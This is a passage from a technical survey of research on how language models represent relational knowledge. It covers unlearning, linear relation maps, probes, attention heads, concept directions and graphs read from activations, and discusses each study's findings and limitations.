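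Counting "Unknown" as broken is risky because a model may have learned to give that answer for a fact it still uses. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can rank the right answer first internally and never write it. The evaluation can also check only the paths in its reference graph, so it would miss any other shortcut the model has. If the model stores the two directions of a fact separately, both need deleting.

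Unlearning can also test whether the false statements a model accepts harm its answers to other questions. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, give the example of a model that says swallows have gills because it treats them as fish. For each wrong answer, they had the model generate a statement that would lead from the question to that answer. They then trained the model to make these statements less likely and true ones more likely. Accuracy on new questions rose by up to 9.6 points for OLMo, 7.1 for Pythia and 8.4 for RedPajama, all models with about 7 billion weights. When they instead trained OLMo to make the wrong answers less likely and the right ones more likely, its accuracy on new questions in one dataset fell from 42.9% to 39.6%.

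This is some of the better evidence that a model's statements depend on each other, since correcting the reasons helped where correcting the answers did not. But the training also reinforced true explanations, which could improve accuracy without removing any false belief. And even if a statement would justify an answer, the model may not have used it to produce that answer.

### Scattered associations or unreliable prompts

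One interpretation is that a model holds many separate associations, each tied to a direction and a type of context, and these agree only as far as the training text did. This would explain why a model can learn one direction of a fact and not the other, and why edits change the wrong facts. It also fits the separate traces that Coda-Forno and colleagues found.

The other interpretation is that the model's knowledge is fairly coherent but many prompts fail to retrieve it. In its favour, GPT-5's reversal gap nearly closes when the model reasons first. The choice of prompt can also make the same model look coherent or incoherent. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested the philosopher W. V. Quine's idea that people's beliefs form a web, with general facts at the centre that they give up last. They presented models with observations that contradict basic science,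 such as a kidney outside the abdomen. Flan-T5-XXL protected the general fact 83.1% of the time when it had to pick the best explanation, but only 7.1% of the time when it had to pick which statement to revise. These results leave it unclear whether the model has a web of belief with a centre.

The interpretations lead to different predictions about editing. If a model's knowledge is one coherent system that it accesses poorly, changing a fact in the weights should also change what follows from it, at least once the model has time to reason. If the associations are separate, the old ones should survive the edit and sometimes resurface. The weak results on RippleEdits favour separate associations, but they come mostly from older models answering immediately. Repeating such tests on current models, with and without reasoning, would be more informative than counting missing spouse relations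 again.

The evidence so far suggests that models learn general rules, such as that marriage is symmetric, and apply them well to facts in their context, including facts they have just written. But they don't seem to apply these rules reliably to a fact while learning it. Much of the agreement between related facts therefore arises when a model works out an answer, and a crawl that takes a single short answer about each entity will miss it. Software can easily add the missing spouse triples by rule, but it should mark them as inferred, because the model may be unable to state them.

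## Reading relations from a model's internal activations

A model that can't name somebody's spouse when asked may still encode the marriage in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can run it on a sentence, record these numbers and look for relations in them.

### Layers, heads and probes

Llama 3.1 8B, which several of the studies below use, has 32 layers, and its activation at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds to these numbers the output of its attention heads and of a component that processes each token separately. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight and brings in information mainly from those with high weights. By the middle layers, the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" contains much information about Davis, including the instrument he played.

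A probe reads one kind of information from these numbers. To train one that detects sentences about animals, a researcher records a model's activations for many sentences and labels each sentence by hand. The simplest probe gives an activation *h* the score

score(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

and answers "animal" if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the answers match the labels, while the language model itself stays the same. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

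A probe's high test score shows that the information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also fit accidental patterns. With 64 training sentences and about 2,000 adjustable weights, it can usually separate the training sentences perfectly even if their labels are random.

Researchers can guard against accidental patterns by training a second probe on scrambled data and comparing the scores. To find out whether the model uses the information, they have to change the activation while the model runs and see whether its output changes.

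### One map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model gets from subjects to objects by a simple rule. For a fixed relation, such as "plays the instrument", the rule would be

o ≈ Ws + b

Here *s* is the middle-layer activation at the subject's last token, and *o* is the final-layer activation from which the model produces the object's first token. *W* is a grid of numbers that multiplies *s*, and *b* is a list of numbers added to the result. Both are the same for every subject. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, *W* has about 16.8 million entries.

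Hernandez and colleagues did not train this map. They took a known subject with activation s₀ and measured how much each number in the output changes when each number in s₀ changes slightly. These rates of change make up *W*. If *F* is the model's real computation, then for subjects close to s₀

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + (F(s₀) − Ws₀)

and the part in brackets is *b*. They averaged *W* and *b* over eight examples. The averaged map changed the output too little from one subject to the next, so they also multiplied *W* by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

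They then applied each map to new subjects and measured its faithfulness, which is how often its top word matched the model's own. The test covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including everyday ones such as the colour of a banana, but only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model for most subjects. For company CEOs, however, no linear method matched GPT-J more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

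The map also allows a causal test. If it describes what the model does, running it backwards should show how to change the subject so that the model gives a different object, o′:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

For instance, to make GPT-J write that Miles Davis plays the guitar, one takes o′ from the guitarist Cat Stevens, calculates Δs and adds it to the activation for Davis. Such edits generally worked better for relations with more faithful maps, with a correlation of 0.84 when Hernandez and colleagues chose the layers that gave the best edits.

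These edits are better evidence than a probe's score because they change the model's own output. However, for almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the maps matched the model's answers. A successful edit therefore shows that the direction Δs influences the answer, but the model may normally compute its answer in a more complicated way.

### Why capitals are easy and fathers are hard

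The differences between relations are just as large in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father.

They could largely predict these scores without using the relation. They put each subject into the neutral phrase "___ is known for" and used a similar calculation to rank the words that the subject's activation makes likely. Relations whose answers ranked high tended to have faithful maps. The correlation across 28 relations was 0.74, and in six other models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

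The proposed explanation is that a linear map works when the model strongly associates the object with the subject. When writing freely, the model mentioned a city's country 96% of the time but a person's father only 11% of the time. If this is right, linear maps work best for facts that a crawl would probably collect anyway, and help least where an elicited graph has the most gaps.

The number of possible answers also affects a map's score. A map can do well on the gender of a first name because there are only two options, even though no name is known for its gender. The score for universities is misleading because the map predicts only the first token of the object, and for 54 of 91 people the model's first token was "University". A map that always gave this token would look fairly faithful, even though it couldn't distinguish the University of Oxford from the University of Chicago.

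Ambiguous names are also a problem when reading relations from activations. The activation for the actor Barry Sobel made the words "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" likely, which Rohweder and colleagues trace to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. In a crawl, a description in the prompt can help to separate such people. A map that uses only the activation at the last token of a name has less information to tell them apart.

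A given *W* may not correspond to just one kind of edge in a graph. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each of 47 relations to the subjects of all the others. Most maps did best on their own relation, but several matched more than 70% of the answers for a different one. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country connected with a capital or a dish. Some of the overlap is superficial. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

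Rohweder and colleagues found similar evidence. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and combined the *b* of the "capital" map with the *Ws* of the "largest city" map. The combination gave the correct capital for 12 countries, the same number as the unmixed "capital" map, while *b* alone gave none. So *b* seems to determine which relation the answer belongs to, while *Ws* supplies information about the country that several relations can share. If so, a *W* is a poor equivalent of a labelled edge. Even the unmixed map missed 10 of the 22 capitals, all of which the model itself gave correctly.

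Some of the failures may be due to estimating each map from only eight examples. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on many more facts per relation and measured how highly they ranked the right object, scoring 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. In the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. Scores peaked about three-quarters of the way through each of three models. But a map trained on many known facts is effectively a probe, and could have learned some of the regularities from those facts rather than reading them from the model.

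### Questions about whole sentences

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, applied the same idea to sentences. They asked whether a model's activation for a sentence contains, in linear form, the answer to a question the model has not yet seen. The questions were which of 20 languages the sentence is in, whether its tense is past, present or future, whether it states an opinion or a fact, and whether it is true.

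Each question had 8,000 to 10,000 sentences. Valer and colleagues recorded the model's activation for each sentence on its own, then separately asked the model the question about that sentence and recorded the probability of each permitted answer. They trained a linear probe on 80% of the sentences to predict these probabilities from the activation, and tested it on the rest. This is stricter than matching only the top answer, because a probe that gives the top answer a probability of 60% is still wrong if the model gives it 99%.

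The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In the middle layers, the probes matched both models' top answers well for tense and truth, with F1 scores of about 0.9 or higher. For language, the score was 0.98 for Llama but only 0.62 for Gemma. A control probe trained on shuffled activations scored 0.05 for language in Llama, 0.36 for tense and 0.49 for truth.

Language and tense were easy to read from the early layers, while scores for opinion and truth peaked in the middle layers. Rewording the truth question hardly affected the results for Llama but changed them considerably for Gemma.

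The method based on rates of change came close to the trained probe only for truth. Valer and colleagues think the method misses some relations that are present in linear form, so a low faithfulness score may be partly due to its failure to detect them.

Of these four questions, truth is the most relevant to an elicited graph, since the graph's statements may be false. But the probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the statement is true. Llama's verdicts had an F1 of 0.86 and Gemma's 0.70, so a probe that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce their errors. A probe can predict a model's answers well even when the model can barely do the task. Llama did slightly worse at telling opinions from facts than a rule that always gives the most common answer, yet the probe predicted Llama's answers with an F1 of 0.88.

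### Can two maps form a path?

If two relations both have linear maps, the path through them should have one too. Applying the first map and then the second gives

W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂ = W₂W₁s + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which again has the form *Ws + b*. In principle, one could go from whale to mammal with the first map and from mammal to lungs with the second, without the model writing anything.

The first map's output isn't the kind of input the second map takes. The first map produces a final-layer activation, which the model would turn into the word "mammal". The second takes the middle-layer activation that the model computes after reading "mammal". Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but there is no reason to expect the numbers to mean the same thing in both layers.

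A researcher could get around this by turning the first output into a word, feeding it to the model and then applying the second map. This works only if the first token identifies the object. The method also closely resembles a path search in an elicited graph, because software joins the two steps. If each map matches the model 87.5% of the time and the errors are independent, about 77% of two-step readings would match at both steps.

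None of these studies chained two maps, so how well that would work is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from Khandelwal and Pavlick, who also measured how well linear maps represent each hop of their two-hop tasks. In the 3B version of Llama 3, the quality of the linear map for the second hop explained 28% of the variation in how visibly the model computed the intermediate answer, while the quality of the map for the first hop explained only 1%. Having a good linear map for each hop is therefore weak evidence of whether the model itself goes through the bridge entity.

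### Recognising the relation from attention heads

A probe can also predict the relation instead of the object. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) gave models sentences with two blanks to fill with names, such as one about the "wife of Bollywood actor ___ and mother of ___". Just before the model wrote the second name, the researchers recorded what each attention head added to the activation. From these recordings, the probe's task was to identify the relation between the two people, in this case "child".

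The sentences came from FewRel, a dataset for testing how well software recognises relations. Popovič and Färber used its validation set, which has 700 examples for each of 16 relations. In the easier test, the probe chose among five relations after training on five examples of each, and in the harder test it chose among all 16.

| Model | 5 relations: each head separately | 5 relations: undivided activation | 5 relations: heads, first name only | 16 relations: F1, each head separately |
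|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% | 83.7% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.1% | 86.6% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1% | 86.8% | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 75.1% | 65.3% | 66.8% |

Separating the heads helps in every model, and size makes little difference. In the third column, the probe uses only what the heads brought in from the first name. Its accuracy is much lower there, so it evidently gets a lot of its information from the other words in the sentence.

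This limits what the results show about stored facts. The sentence already contains the words "mother of", and the probe can succeed by detecting how the model has understood them. It might do just as well with an invented family. Popovič and Färber found that only 5 to 8% of the errors fitted the crudest shortcut, in which the probe relies on individual words typical of a relation, but this doesn't show that the model knows the facts as well as understanding the sentences that state them.

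Results vary widely between relations. With Llama 3.1 8B, F1 was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to and 40% for "part of". The probe was more precise for relations that have few distinct objects in Wikidata, and for relations whose subject and object are rarely connected in other ways. "Part of" is broad, and a pair it connects may also fit "located in" or "member of". Precision was also higher when the example sentences for a relation resembled each other and when the probe relied on fewer heads.

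Popovič and Färber stress that these are only correlations. The probe also has no option for "no relation", so it can label an edge but can't detect whether the edge should exist.

### Synonyms, opposites and kinds

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied the relations closest to (whale, is a, mammal). They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. The relations were synonymy (happy and joyful), antonymy (happy and sad), hypernymy, where the second word is more general (dog and animal), and hyponymy, where it is more specific (dog and beagle). They also included 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and trained a probe to tell the five groups apart. No word appeared in both the training and test data.

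Among the three models tested, Pythia 70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the probes worked better in the larger ones. In every model, the signal was spread broadly around the middle layers, with no layer devoted to a relation. Probes generally worked better on a layer's complete output than on its attention part or its token-by-token part alone.

Diera and Scherp used a sparse autoencoder to find out which parts of the signal matter. This separate network rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a set of 32,768, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. For each relation in Llama, they picked the 256 features that a probe relied on most. They added these features to unrelated pairs to see whether the probe would now detect the relation, and removed them from related pairs to see whether it would stop.

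| Relation | Best probe accuracy in Llama | Net rise in pairs given this label after adding features | Pairs that lost the correct label after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 98% | 79 points | 62% |
| Hyponymy | 84% | 75 points | 41% |
| Hypernymy | 75% | 69 points | 35% |
| Synonymy | 74% | 66 points | 24% |

Changing 256 random features had less than a tenth of the effect. But the test is nearly circular, because Diera and Scherp chose the features that a probe relied on and then measured the effect on the probe. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether Llama's own output changes, so the experiment gives no evidence that Llama uses these features when it writes that a whale is a mammal.

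They also swapped the two words in each pair, which should turn hypernymy into hyponymy and vice versa. In Llama, accuracy after the swap fell by 7 points for pairs that were originally hypernyms and by 24 points for pairs that were originally hyponyms. The probe therefore often detects that two words belong to the same hierarchy without reliably detecting which is more general. This would make it hard to decide which way the arrow between them should point in a graph.

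Diera and Scherp mention that Aspillaga and colleagues used such probes to build graphs of concepts in 2021 and found several inaccuracies in how the concepts were organised.

### Distances between moral concepts

Probes for separate concepts can also show how the concepts relate to each other. A trained probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine measures how similar two directions are:

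cos(w, v) = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (|w| |v|)

It is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes, one for each category in a psychological theory of morality: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned to separate 32 sentences about its category from 32 matched neutral ones. In OLMo 2 1B, the average cosine between the six probes' directions was 0.26. For six non-moral concepts, including tense and topic, the same method gave an average of only 0.013.

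The moral concepts therefore share something while remaining distinct. They may share an emotional tone, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are usually upsetting, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test this. The cosine depends heavily on the comparison sentences. When all six non-moral probes used the same neutral sentences instead of matched ones, their average cosine rose to 0.53, well above the moral figure.

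The theory predicts two groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. The directions showed no sign of this grouping, but the test could hardly have detected it. Six concepts can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten. Instead, care and sanctity ended up in the same cluster in 10 of the 16 layers. I would not rely much on this pairing, because in the seventh layer, for example, the cosine between care and sanctity was 0.23, below the average, while the cosine between loyalty and authority was 0.33.

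Reblitz-Richardson also trained a probe for each pair of categories on moral dilemmas in which the two conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a patient's pain. The directions of the two categories accounted for about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for two categories that weren't involved. The dilemma's direction therefore slightly reflects both categories, but most of it comes from something else.

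Cosines like these could define a network of concepts. Its links would have strengths, but unlike the links in a knowledge graph, they would have no direction or name. For example, we can't tell from a cosine of 0.33 between loyalty and authority whether one supports, requires or resembles the other.

### A graph for every layer

The method of Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling LLMs*, does produce named relations. They gave Llama 2 7B claims such as "Charlemagne was crowned emperor on Christmas Day" and had it judge whether each was true. Then they turned the activations at every layer into a graph:

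1. They added together the activations at the ends of the nouns and verbs in the claim.
2. They inserted this sum into a second prompt in place of a placeholder, "x".
3. The model, continuing from the second prompt, wrote a list of facts, such as IsDate(Christmas Day, December 25).
4. Software converted the facts into triples and joined them.

Repeating this for each layer gives a series of graphs that shows how the information changes as the model processes the claim. Facts from the early layers are mostly about individual words, while those from later layers concern the claim itself. The graphs can also show where the model misrepresents something and then misjudges the claim.

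The model writes these triples too, so they are partly another set of answers. Given a blurred activation that suggests Charlemagne, the model could add a familiar fact about him that the activation did not contain. The graphs also often don't match the model's verdict. On average, only 14% of layers matched Llama's verdict when it judged a claim from a general fact-checking collection to be false, compared with 54% when it judged one to be true.

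Llama's verdicts were right for only about 58% of these 1,000 claims. Always answering "true" would have scored 73%, because 726 of the claims were true. A stronger model might give more coherent graphs. Bronzini later worked with Valer on the sentence-level study, which tests for linear relations but doesn't build graphs.

### Activations compared with answers

Reading activations requires the model's weights, and companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Outsiders could draw a graph from GPT-5.1's text output, for example, but they can't train a probe on its activations. The largest model in these studies has 27 billion weights, and most have 8 billion or fewer.

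Researchers also have to choose the relations in advance. Hernandez and colleagues used 47, while in GPTKB 2.0 the model supplied more than 200,000, though many were near-duplicates. Availability bias is therefore even stronger here than in a crawl. Researchers can't use a map or a probe to discover that a model has a lot of information about banned books unless somebody included a relation for it. Both methods also need a list of subjects, and a map returns an object for any subject, even when the relation doesn't apply, so the "company CEO" map would return an answer for a whale.

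However, activations can reveal facts that a model doesn't state. Hernandez and colleagues misled GPT-J by repeating a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and having it complete the sentence again. GPT-J gave the right answer in only 2% of nearly 12,000 such prompts. When they applied their maps to the activations for the subject, the right answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time.

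Those facts were easy to get, since GPT-J produced them when the prompt wasn't misleading. Gekhman and colleagues provide a better example of hidden knowledge, because their probe identified correct answers that the model they tested almost never generated. But the probe had to choose from a list of existing answers. A linear map can search the whole vocabulary, though it finds only the first token of an answer. It also works poorly for relations like "father", where a crawl is likely to leave gaps.

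Researchers could combine the two approaches on a model with open weights. They would first crawl the model for subjects, relations and objects, then change the activations behind a sample of the edges to see whether the model's answers change as the graph predicts. Gemma 4 26B would be a natural candidate, since Giordano and colleagues have already extracted a graph of more than 200,000 triples about Germany from it.
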